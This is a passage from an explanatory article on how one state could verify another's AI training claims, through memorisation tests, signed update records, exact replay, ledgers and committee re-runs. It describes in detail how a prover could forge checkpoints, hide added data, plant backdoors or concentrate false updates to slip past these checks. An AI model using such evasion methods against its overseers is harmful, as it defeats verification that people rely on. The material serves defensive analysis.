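Suppose the average held-out error falls from 3.20 to 3.15 during the segment because the model is improving generally. The error on a document that A says it used in that segment falls from 3.30 to 3.10. Its memorisation rises from −0.10 to 0.05, so Δ is 0.15. The error on another document, which was not used in the segment, falls from 3.00 to 2.95. Its Δ is zero, even though the model predicts it better than the first document throughout.

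The Δ of a single document is noisy, so the verifier samples many. To check the declared order, it finds the median Δ for documents drawn from the whole dataset and counts how many documents from the declared segment have a Δ above that median. If the declared order is false, about half should be above it. If 65 out of 100 are, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 0.2 per cent.

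A similar comparison shows whether A skipped some of the data it declared. The verifier finds the value of Δ below which the lowest tenth of held-out items fall. Suppose 1 per cent of a fully trained segment falls below this value. If A skipped half the segment, the skipped half behaves like held-out data, and the share below the value rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. The verifier divides this by the held-out share of 10 per cent and gets 0.55, so A skipped at most about 55 per cent of the segment. The calculation assumes that A skipped items at random. A hostile prover might instead skip near-copies of documents it kept, which the model would learn anyway.

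### Four kinds of doctored transcript

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used Pythia, a family of models whose developer, EleutherAI, had published the checkpoints and the exact data order. In honest runs, memorisation of each segment was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Testing 1 per cent of the data was usually enough to show this pattern, and sometimes 0.1 per cent was enough. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It faded towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. In the last checkpoints it had nearly disappeared from the Pythia model with 70 million weights but was still clear in the one with a billion.

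The first forgery joined two training runs, switching from one to the other after the ninth checkpoint. A could do this to hide what the second run had learned before the join. The weights changed suddenly at the join, and memorisation of earlier segments stopped abruptly there, because the second run had never seen that data in that order.

A forger can avoid the jump by inventing checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones. Choi and colleagues did this between the fifth checkpoint and the last, choosing the points so that the held-out error followed an ordinary curve. The invented checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data that supposedly produced them, so they failed the test even with a 1 per cent sample. This improves on re-running with a fixed tolerance, which a straight line of tiny steps could fool. A forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the right data,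 but that would move the weights further and might show up as an unusually large change.

Across 20 random seeds, the test also consistently distinguished honest segments from those with 5, 50 or 95 per cent of their data removed. Its bound was poor for the smallest Pythia model but good for the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. A high score doesn't prove that data is missing, so the verifier has to re-run the segment to check.

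The memorisation test failed to detect added data, the case B cares about most. Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code from GitHub to a single segment. The declared documents still left their normal traces, and the verifier couldn't test for documents it didn't know about. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it on the declared data gave visibly different weights.

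A prover that expects a check for unusual segments can spread undeclared data over the whole run, so that no segment stands out. Re-running a few random segments should then expose the additions, because nearly every segment's declaration is false. The prover can also drop as much declared data as it adds, which keeps the change in the weights normal but risks failing the subtraction test. A modest addition to a few segments passes all of these checks.

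### What the low cost leaves out

The new tests require 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. The verifier computes errors for four samples, each 1 per cent of the data, and computing an error takes about a third as much work as a training step (4 × 1 per cent × ⅓). Re-running a segment of the training adds to this. In the GPT-2 experiment, one segment was an eighteenth of the run, or 5.6 per cent of the training computation. Re-running is also how the verifier confirms that data was added, so the tests included in the 1.3 per cent are the part of the protocol least useful against hidden data.

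If B can't get the right hardware to re-run the chosen segment, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could re-run it instead, save checkpoints at shorter intervals and submit the segment to the same tests. They leave this idea for others to explore.

### Small additions

Three years later, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared the memorisation check with a system that records every update during training and replays 1 per cent of them. The memorisation check could not reliably detect added data. Replaying updates almost always detected data added at rates that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. Liu and Sharma tested their system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

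Liu and Sharma spread the added text evenly over the run, which gives random checks many chances to find it. If a prover put its additions into only ten updates, replaying 1 per cent of all updates would catch at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time. A small number of documents can plant a backdoor, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect insertions that small. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights. A prover might also temporarily use a lower step size than it reported, so that an addition doesn't cause a suspiciously large change.

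Verifiers also need to inspect the training code. Baker and colleagues describe a prover whose "training" program overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Re-running that program would reproduce the weights exactly, so this check alone would not expose the deception.

### Reading the data from a finished model

It would help B to learn from the weights themselves what A had left out. Researchers have made some progress on this since 2025, mostly with open models.

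The order of training data has a lasting effect on a model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well finished models predicted their training texts and compared this with the order in which the models had seen them. The models predicted later texts slightly better. The correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was clear with enough texts. The researchers also tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from open ones. In all but six, the probability of so strong a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

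The method also revealed an apparent error in a public training record. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of its text collection. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the version with duplicates. B could run the same test on A's final model without any checkpoints. B would still need some of A's training data in the order it was used, although Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A match would support A's account of the data it declared, but wouldn't rule out training on other data.

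Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, using the numbers the model computed internally while reading a question. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An inspector might use this to check the order of A's fine-tuning stages, but A could blur the signal by repeating an old set, which made it look recent in the experiment.

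Recovering the data itself is harder. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for documents that would move a model's weights from their values before fine-tuning towards their values afterwards. A model trained on the documents they found sorted news stories into four categories with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent when trained on randomly selected text and 88 per cent when trained on the real data. On film reviews, the accuracy was only 64 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the real data. The search finds useful substitutes for the original data, so B might learn from it what kind of material A had used, but not which documents.

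Two methods estimate only the proportions of different kinds of training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture used in fine-tuning from the released weights, with an average error of about 12 percentage points on a small GPT-2. An error that size would hide attack code that made up 5 per cent of the data. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the pre-training mixture from text that the model generates, on the assumption that the code it writes resembles the code it was trained on. If A had trained its model to refuse requests for attack code, B might get a misleading sample.

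B could also test whether A's model predicts a particular collection of attack code suspiciously well. Such tests, called membership inference, are weak evidence, because B can't tell how well the model would have predicted the code without training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) proposes sounder alternatives, including canaries. A canary is a made-up text that somebody picks at random from a large set and inserts in the data. If the model predicts it far better than the others in the set, the model almost certainly trained on it. B could plant canaries in public collections of attack code before A gathers its data, though this wouldn't reveal training on code that A's own agencies had written.

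### Secrecy and reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the training data, weights and code, which A would not allow. They suggest that the prover could instead give the verifier only fingerprints of these files and supply the files themselves on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) develops a similar arrangement, in which a mutually trusted data centre receives the full transcript, re-runs segments and tests memorisation. B would then learn the results without seeing A's files. But the two states would have to build a facility that neither could secretly control, and A would have to bring its most valuable files there.

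Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem because the model produces its own data during training, so A can't hash the whole dataset first and derive the order from the result. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches by computing a new seed for each batch, but they say it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. There, A would know the current weights while the next batch was being made, which the seed was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues think the gap might be closable if the verifier could check that the prover isn't generating data in a way that helps an attack. They also noted in 2025 that proof-of-training-data had so far undergone only limited experimental testing.

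## Sealing each update while training is under way

If the prover, A, can't hash its whole dataset in advance, it can still commit to each batch during training by sending B a fingerprint of the batch and of the resulting weights at every update. When training ends, B already holds a fixed history of it. This blocks most known forgeries, which start from finished weights and work backwards. The method also suits reinforcement learning, although A could still tamper with the model's attempts before fingerprinting them.

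Timing alone can't show that the history is real, because A could train its real model in secret, invent a history, and then send the fingerprints one at a time at a believable pace. So somebody also has to re-run some of the updates, and A must not learn which ones until it has committed to their results. Liu and Sharma based Training Witnesses on this idea.

### What the record contains

A recording program runs on the prover's machines during training. For each update, it stores fingerprints of the batch, the weights before and after, and the optimiser state (running averages of earlier slopes, which most modern update rules use along with the current slope). It hashes these with the previous record and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.01, the program re-runs the update immediately. The prover can't predict which updates will be re-run, because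 the choice depends on results it has already committed to. It also can't try many versions of an update until one avoids a re-run, because the program mixes in a secret that changes after each use.

Every record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so if A alters record 500, the fingerprint in record 501 no longer matches. The program also signs each record with a new key computed from the previous key. The verifier checks the signatures and that each update starts from the weights the previous one ended with.

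Re-running on the spot avoids two problems of proof-of-learning. The chips are the same, so an honest re-run matches exactly and needs no tolerance. And A doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints, because the program keeps the old optimiser state only briefly and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update. The drawback is that B never sees the re-run, only a signed record that it matched.

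The program also seals the training code and limits its size, since code with a dataset written into it could teach the model things that no declared batch contained. The verifier doesn't have to see this code but does have to know that it stayed the same. That isn't enough for B, because code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, as in the example from Baker and colleagues, could stay the same throughout.

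### Fingerprints of weights and text

Hashing billions of weights at every step is slow, so the program first shrinks them. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix, θ, by a fixed random matrix Q and hashes the much shorter result, θQ. Suppose a row has three weights, (3, 6, 0), and Q has a single column, (⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The result is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. Changing any one weight changes the result, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5 has to change at least two together, for example by changing the row to (5, 5, 0). If Q has l columns, the cheat must change at least l + 1 weights in the row to keep the result the same. When the program re-runs an update, it also compares one weight picked at random, because this check is more likely to expose a cheat who has altered many weights.

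For text, the program stores an ordinary hash of the batch and, in addition, a number for every stretch of L tokens:

h = (d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L) mod p

The d's are the tokens' code numbers, a is a fixed base, and p is a large prime. With L = 3 and a = 10, the tokens 4, 7, 2, 5 give 472 and 725. To check whether A used a passage, B computes the passage's numbers and looks for them in the record. If they are absent and every update is genuine, A didn't train the model on that exact passage. However, B must already have the text, and A can hide it by changing one token in every L.

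As Liu and Sharma define these numbers, a verifier that receives them in order and knows a and p could reconstruct the training data, although they describe their record as privacy-preserving. In the example, 725 − 10 × 472 = 5 − 4 × 1,000, so two neighbouring numbers reveal the token that dropped out (4) and the token that came in (5). The same subtraction works with a large prime and real text. To prevent this, A would have to put the numbers somewhere B could query but not read.

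### What the tests covered

For the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested, with 2 billion weights split across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The chips do much of the extra work while they wait for each other's data. A frontier run uses thousands of chips, and the tests don't show how large the overhead would be at that scale.

The system almost always caught poisoning-sized attacks that swapped or removed training sequences, as it did with added text, and the detection rates matched the researchers' theory. The researchers also attacked the projection directly. Starting from a model with 100 million weights, they tried to change its predictions on malicious sequences while preserving its ordinary predictions and its projection. The projection exposed all the altered models they plotted. The closer they kept the projection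 to the original, the less they could change the predictions on malicious sequences without spoiling the ordinary ones.

### One false update

Random checks are much weaker against a prover that concentrates its cheating than against the evenly spread attacks in these tests. For a run with at least k false updates, Liu and Sharma prove that

P(the verifier accepts) ≤ εᵏ, where ε is at least 1 − p_check

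and p_check is the share of updates that the program re-runs. At 1 per cent, ε is at least 0.99. With one false update, then, the theorem guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of detection, and A would need to falsify about 300 updates before the chance reached 95 per cent.

The guarantee can be far weaker than that. If A changes only weights, in a way that the projection misses, and leaves the optimiser state as an honest step would, only the check on one randomly picked weight could catch the change. In a model with 2 billion weights, that check would almost certainly miss a change to a hundred of them. The attack on the projection suggests that useful changes of this kind are hard to find, but that evidence comes from an experiment on a small model.

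A false update can also be as large as A likes, because the theorem concerns only the number of false updates. A could copy the current weights, fine-tune the copy on attack code in another building, and record the result as the outcome of one ordinary step. The entry would match those before and after it, and the program would have a one in a hundred chance of re-running that step. Liu and Sharma mention the option of recording the model's top predictions on each batch. That might expose a crude swap, but a lightly fine-tuned copy would probably predict ordinary text much as before.

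They argue that a cheat can't repeat the run until it gets lucky, because with a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection this would take about 100 full training runs. That is roughly right if A makes 460 false updates, but if it makes only one, it would succeed at the first attempt 99 times out of 100. To catch a single false update reliably, the program would have to re-run almost every update, so A would do nearly all its training twice. Two states might accept that much extra computation for an important treaty if they trusted the program doing the re-runs.

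### Could a state forge the recording program?

In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that the recording program runs inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of its own correct execution. Such systems are slow. The fast version, whose overheads they measured, instead uses white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that somebody who can read it, run it and tamper with its memory still can't extract its secret keys. They call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for other uses or modify it unnoticed. They gave the software to a coding agent running Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid but false record. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours, though they don't claim that the program is exhaustively secure.

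White-box cryptography has a poor record. In the WhibOx contest, designers submit scrambled programs and others attack them. No entry in the 2017 edition survived more than 28 days, according to the organisers. The 2021 edition tested programs that sign messages, as the recording program does. Attackers broke all 97 entries, according to Ledger's *whitebox ecdsa*. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) reports that none lasted more than about two days. It also points out that hiding the key may be worthless by itself, because an attacker can copy the whole program and use it to sign whatever he wants. States have people who know this field. For example, Gebhardt, Klein and colleagues, who published a systematic overview of attacks on such programs in *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* (2022), work at Germany's federal office for information security.

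A would have time to try to extract the key, because a large training run lasts for weeks or months and A could study the program before starting. Changing the key at every step wouldn't help much, since each key is computed from the last, so anyone who extracts one can compute all the later ones. B could send a freshly scrambled version every few days, but A would then be running its rival's unreadable software next to its most valuable weights, with a connection to the verifier. If A could understand the program well enough to be sure that it wasn't stealing anything, A would probably be close to being able to forge its seals. So the fast version seems reasonable for its intended use, a public leaderboard for researchers, but unsuitable for A and B.

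### Why another machine gets a different answer

The alternative is to re-run updates on machines that A doesn't control, perhaps in a data centre that both sides trust. A would send its fingerprints during training, B would pick updates after receiving them, and A would save files only for the updates B picked. Nobody would need to trust a program on A's machines. But the other machines may have different chips, and then even an honest re-run won't match the fingerprints.

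Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a tiny example. Two Nvidia chips work out

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 gives 0.0020, but the L40S gives 0 because it loses the small terms when adding them to the large ones. Chips differ in how many products they add at once and how many digits they keep while adding. In one common 16-bit format, chips of the A100's generation add sixteen products in two groups of eight and keep 24 binary digits, while the next generation of data-centre chips adds all sixteen together and keeps 25.

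### Logging the direction of rounding

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made results from different chips match by computing with more digits than the model needs and rounding after every layer. The results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference, but sometimes it makes the difference larger. If one chip gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the error carries into later layers.

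The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded. Here it logs "down", so the auditor, who would have rounded 2.5001 up to 3, rounds down to 2 instead. But if the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both would normally round to 3, and an auditor told to round down would get 2. So the trainer logs "ignore" whenever its value is already very close to the rounded one. This works as long as the difference between the chips' results is small compared with the gap between neighbouring rounded values.

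They trained the image network ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare, using three types of Nvidia chip. In every pairing, the auditor got exactly the trainer's weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. But each step processed only 512 tokens, so at the same rate a run of 400 billion tokens would produce roughly 15 petabytes of log, and a bigger model would log more per token. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 of the some 90 million values logged per step, but nobody could tell in advance which 20.

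The log gives the trainer a little freedom to cheat. If A knows which chip the auditor uses, it can find the values that fall near a rounding boundary and choose which way each is rounded. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this only lets A pick among models that honest training on the declared data could have produced, and that A can't use it to plant a backdoor of its choice. They leave a full analysis to later work. A more practical obstacle is that the method needs extra precision, while large developers train with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number because that is much faster.

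### Exact replay in 2026

Newer systems need no rounding log. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps, bit for bit, on an ordinary processor or on an Nvidia or Apple chip. Their software, which *Verde* (2025) had already used to settle disputes between trainers, adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Where machines follow different conventions, it uses those of the least capable. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a single device can repeat a step that the original cluster split among 48.

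Training this way was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, not counting the time spent hashing the model's state at every step. The actual run included hashing, which raised the slowdown on the full cluster from 5.2 times to about 6.7. Donaghy and colleagues say an audit guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only once auditors have checked every step. The researchers hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps, which requires publishing all the data.

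Two months later, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced the overhead in *CertiSum* by avoiding rounding instead of controlling it. They train with 4-bit numbers, which can take only a few values, multiplied by a scale that is a power of two. The products are therefore whole multiples of some small unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, the chip's 32-bit running total can hold every partial sum exactly, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This condition held for 99.2 per cent of the matrix-multiplication results they examined. The software checks it as it goes, which takes little computation, and computes the remaining sums by a slower, exact method.

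AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results in a 200-step test on a model with 8 billion weights. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, making the results match exactly added 12 to 60 per cent to the time of ordinary 4-bit training with larger inputs, and up to 77 per cent with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, exact training was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. A full-length run on thousands of chips would be a much harder test, but exact training no longer looks prohibitively slow.

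Badash and colleagues leave A's training software unchanged and simulate A's chips on an ordinary processor. Their simulator exactly reproduced all 100,000 random matrix multiplications they tested, on three generations of Nvidia chip. It doesn't yet cover other operations, such as the attention step in language models, or sums split across many chips, and they haven't applied it to a complete model. If they can extend it to one, A could train at full speed and B would run the slow simulation.

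Requiring an exact match removes the tolerance that earlier forgers exploited. Fabricated checkpoints placed along a straight line would fail, and a substitute batch would have to produce precisely the same update. A joint data centre could catch even a single false step by re-running every step, and it could run the segments in parallel because each starts from a saved checkpoint. With the overhead that Rhyner and colleagues measured for larger inputs, training and complete replay together would take a little over two to a little over three times the computing of an ordinary 4-bit run.

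## What a blockchain entry about training or compute proves

In the schemes described so far, A sends its fingerprints directly to B. If the two later disagree about what A sent and when, other countries can't easily tell who is right. A shared ledger, which is a list of entries that many participants keep in identical copies, would settle the dispute. The best-known kind is a blockchain, in which fingerprints link blocks of entries in a chain, as they link the records in *Training Witnesses*. If somebody changes an old entry, everybody else still has the original.

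*Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (Persi Paoli and Vestergaard, 2021), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two types of ledger. Anyone can join an open ledger such as Bitcoin's, but whoever controls more than half of its computing power can sometimes rewrite past entries. A permissioned ledger admits only known participants, so its safety depends on who they are. A and B would probably want a permissioned ledger, with several neutral states holding copies, because two participants alone would deadlock as soon as they disagreed.

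### An unalterable entry can still be false

An entry about training would typically contain fingerprints of the data and checkpoints, the time, the amount of work that A says it did, and perhaps a deposit that A loses if it is caught cheating. The data and weights stay off the ledger because they are too large and too secret. After posting the entry, A can't substitute different files or claim that it posted the fingerprints earlier than it did.

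Recording a figure on a blockchain does not make it true. If A uses 10²⁶ FLOP and posts 10²⁵, the ledger will preserve the wrong figure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that such records make AI trustworthy among the field's misconceptions, and points out that a record of where training data came from does not prove where it came from. Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised networks for AI, makes software that issues a receipt when somebody runs a finished model, but it too cautions that "a receipt is not a lie detector" (Ortega, Decker and Boneville, *Introducing REE*).

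Nuclear inspectors face an easier version of this problem, because a shipment has a sender and a receiver who can contradict each other, while a training run has only the developer. Even so, according to Persi Paoli and Vestergaard, the International Atomic Energy Agency's software could match 95 per cent of domestic reports of nuclear shipments and receipts, but only 25 per cent of reports on foreign transfers. A shared ledger could help, and in 2020 Finland's nuclear regulator and two research partners launched a prototype. Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes how facilities can record their material on it while access rules protect confidential figures. Even for nuclear material, Persi Paoli and Vestergaard expect ledgers to complement physical inspection, not replace it, since a badly applied serial number can make a perfectly kept record worthless.

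The ledger also can't reveal work that nobody posted, such as the training of a second model on chips that B doesn't know about. Entries would deserve more trust if they came from hardware that A couldn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, which would sit on a data centre's network cables. Without such hardware, somebody has to compare the entries with the training itself.

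### How OVIG checks the entries

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a ledger with random re-runs. The method is meant for a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model.

The customer first publishes the task, including the starting model, the data, the training rules, the random seeds, the number of steps and the largest mismatch that checkers will tolerate. The ledger holds Merkle roots of the model and data, and the smaller items in full. The provider then trains as instructed and saves a checkpoint every s steps (s is called the stride). After training, it posts one Merkle root for all the checkpoints and another for the final model. The first checkpoint must match the published starting model, and the last must match the model that the customer receives. Each interval starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so there is no gap between intervals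 in which the provider could alter the model.

The protocol chooses which intervals to check only after the provider has made its entries. It computes the choice from those entries and a number that didn't exist at the time, such as the fingerprint of a later block. The provider then hands over the checkpoints and data for the chosen intervals, and every member of a committee re-runs those intervals. The provider passes if a majority accepts.

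OVIG needs a tolerance, as proof-of-learning did, because the committee's chips may differ from the provider's. It compares gradients instead of weights. At the end of an interval, each committee member computes the gradient, which is the slope of the error for every trainable weight, once with the weights from the re-run and once with the provider's, using the same batch. It then sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them with limits at 23 points in the sorted list, from near the smallest to the largest. It does this separately for absolute and relative differences.

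The sorted list of differences can reveal cheating that a single distance misses. Suppose there are four weights, and honest re-runs differ by 3 in each weight. The straight-line distance is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. A cheat who changes only one weight, by 6, produces the same distance, but the largest difference is 6 instead of 3.

To set the limits before the job starts, somebody trains honestly for a few intervals, re-runs them on many kinds of chip and records the largest difference for each weight. Su and colleagues used nine Nvidia chip models and one from AMD, and tripled the limits as a safety margin for the attack tests. The older trick of declaring steps close to zero doesn't work here, because the customer has fixed the step size in advance.

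### What the tests found

The researchers tested OVIG on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. When the researchers tripled the limits from one dataset and applied them to another, at most 1.1 per cent of honest steps were rejected.

They then tried four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with less precision than declared, and slightly altering the input data. OVIG detected every instance. The average differences ranged from 700 to more than two million times the permitted size.

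In a harder test, the attacker knew the check's limits and at each step added the largest push towards a chosen wrong answer that the check would allow. The targets were 100 examples that the model only narrowly got right. Without OVIG, the attack changed 86 per cent of the answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and all those of the two classifiers, but with OVIG it changed none. On Qwen3-4B, the typical push closed about one seventy-thousandth of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. The attack lasted only 100 steps, and closing the gap would take about seven million even if the pushes added up perfectly. Ordinary benchmarks would have been little help in detecting manipulation, since in another experiment ten successful manipulations lowered an image classifier's accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

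Earlier schemes did worse against the same attacker, and each failed in at least one setting. The memorisation test from proof-of-training-data let through 86 per cent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B, the same share as with no check. A scheme that compares the model with copies trained on other servers let through 64 per cent. Proof-of-learning's distance test stopped every attack when the stride was one step but none when it was 2,000 steps. The comparison is a little unfair because Su and colleagues rebuilt only the central test of each scheme. Choi and colleagues' full proof-of-training-data protocol, for example, also re-runs some segments.

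OVIG added 14.3 per cent to the computation when it saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, used a committee of five and checked 5 per cent of intervals. Saving checkpoints at that interval instead of at every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. These figures are for a run of a million steps that trained only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and they exclude the work of measuring the limits. Training all 4 billion would need roughly 160 times the storage. Su and colleagues acknowledge that limits measured in one setting may fail after large changes to the model or hardware, and nobody has yet tried them on a frontier model trained from scratch.

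### Deposits and penalties

OVIG's detection results apply only to the intervals that the committee opens. In the million-step run, the committee opens 25 of the 500 intervals. If exactly one interval is false, the committee has a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

The protocol makes up for this with money. The provider puts down a deposit, and if any sampled interval fails, it loses its fee and pays a penalty, L, out of the deposit. Cheating is a bad bet if

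L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − η) − R

where C is the cost of honest training, C′ the cost of the dishonest kind, V anything else that the provider gains by getting away with it, p the chance of detection, η the chance that honest work fails the check, and R the fee. For the run above, Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of $493 would be enough. If the committee checked only 1 per cent of the intervals, the figure would be $2,436.

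A does all the training it declares and more, so it saves nothing, and C − C′ in the formula is at most zero. It also receives no fee. If p is 5 per cent and η is 0.5 per cent, as Su and colleagues assume, the penalty must be about 0.95V / 0.045, or 21 times the value of the secret. If a hidden ability to attack B's power grid were worth $10 billion to A, the deposit would have to be about $211 billion.

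Much of this field relies on making cheating unprofitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) doesn't try to prevent every attack, only to ensure that nobody profits by skipping work. Checkers may also approve everything without checking if cheating is rare, so the protocol gives them flags to find. In *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the trainer builds a hidden mark into the weights during each stretch of training, computed from the weights of the stretch before. Forging the chain of marks took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one, which a state could easily supply.

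### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Other protocols accept a result unless somebody objects. The objector repeats the computation, and if the answers differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong. *Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates the idea with a computation in four stages. Suppose the computation starts from 2 and the stages are to multiply by 3, add 4, multiply by 5 and subtract 1. One party reports 6, 10, 50 and 49, and the other reports 6, 10, 60 and 59. They agree up to 10, so the referee only has to work out 10 × 5.

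*Verde*, by researchers at Gensyn and elsewhere, lets a referee find where two training runs diverge. Two trainers carry out the same task and send the referee fingerprints of, say, 20 checkpoints each. The referee finds the first checkpoint whose fingerprints differ. Both trainers then re-run the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one, saving 20 new checkpoints along the way, and the process repeats until a single training step remains. For a run of a million steps, this takes five rounds, and each trainer repeats less than 6 per cent of its work. For the remaining step, the trainers send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if they agree on its inputs, recomputes it. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run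 the model.

A trainer can't escape by stalling. In a similar game that Srivastava and colleagues built on their rounding logs, a trainer that doesn't answer in time fails the audit.

*Verde* guarantees that the referee will accept the honest result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a false result. If they all agree on the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Honest trainers also have to get identical numbers, which requires the slower, exactly reproducible arithmetic described earlier. *TAO* (2025) avoids this requirement by giving each operation its own error tolerance, but it checks the outputs of finished models, not their training.

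A blockchain can't easily act as *Verde*'s referee. Participants in many blockchains jointly run small programs called smart contracts, but Allen and colleagues note that these can't handle the large matrix multiplications a referee may have to recompute. Gensyn's network doesn't yet sell verified training. The only live product described in Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* is a market for information, which opened in April 2026.

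### When the prover is a state

In OVIG and *Verde*, the customer chooses the data and the training rules. A would choose its own data and rules, so even a perfect re-run would show only that A had trained on the files that match its fingerprints. Someone would still have to read those files to check whether they contained attack code.

OVIG also needs a committee with an honest majority. If A and B appointed the members, each side's appointees might vote as their government wished, and the outcome would depend on whoever held the remaining seats. Narrowing is better suited to rivals because it needs only one honest party, and B has a strong incentive to look for a violation. It also protects A from a false accusation, since B would have to name an operation and the referee would recompute it. The referee's task is small enough for an ordinary computer that both sides have inspected. But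 B could object only after repeating A's entire run, using all of A's data.

The states would also have to share some of the preparation. Su and colleagues assume that whoever measures the limits is honest. If A supplied the chips for the measurements, it could pick or alter some to give unusually noisy results, which would make the limits too loose. B could instead choose chips at random from A's data centres and measure them with A watching. The choice of intervals also shouldn't depend on a ledger that either state might influence. After A had posted its checkpoints, each state could commit to a secret random number, and then both could reveal their numbers and combine them to choose the intervals. If A refused to reveal its number, it would fail the check.

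No realistic deposit would deter A, but losing the agreement might. If B caught A cheating, B could resume its own development and tell everybody why. Shavit's "covert adversary" fears this outcome, but it works as a deterrent only if detection is likely. A 5 per cent sample is too small, because a prover that joins two training runs, as in the forgery that Choi and colleagues tested, may leave only one false interval, at the join. Baker and colleagues think that low-compute tests on every segment would defend against this better than re-running a few segments. The alternative is to re-run every interval, as a joint data centre could.

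A would find it hardest to accept the assumption that it can open its data in a dispute. OVIG offers no privacy during an audit, and each committee member receives the actual checkpoints and training examples. A and B could move the re-runs into a data centre that both trust, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such infrastructure "a tall order". Otherwise, A would need a way to prove that a re-run would succeed without letting anyone perform one.

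## Proving facts about training without showing the model or data

Re-running every step is the most reliable check on a training record, but whoever does it needs A's weights and data, which A most wants to keep from B. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

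Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. To test him, she hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he has to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers would make her practically certain that the colours differ, without her learning which ball is red.

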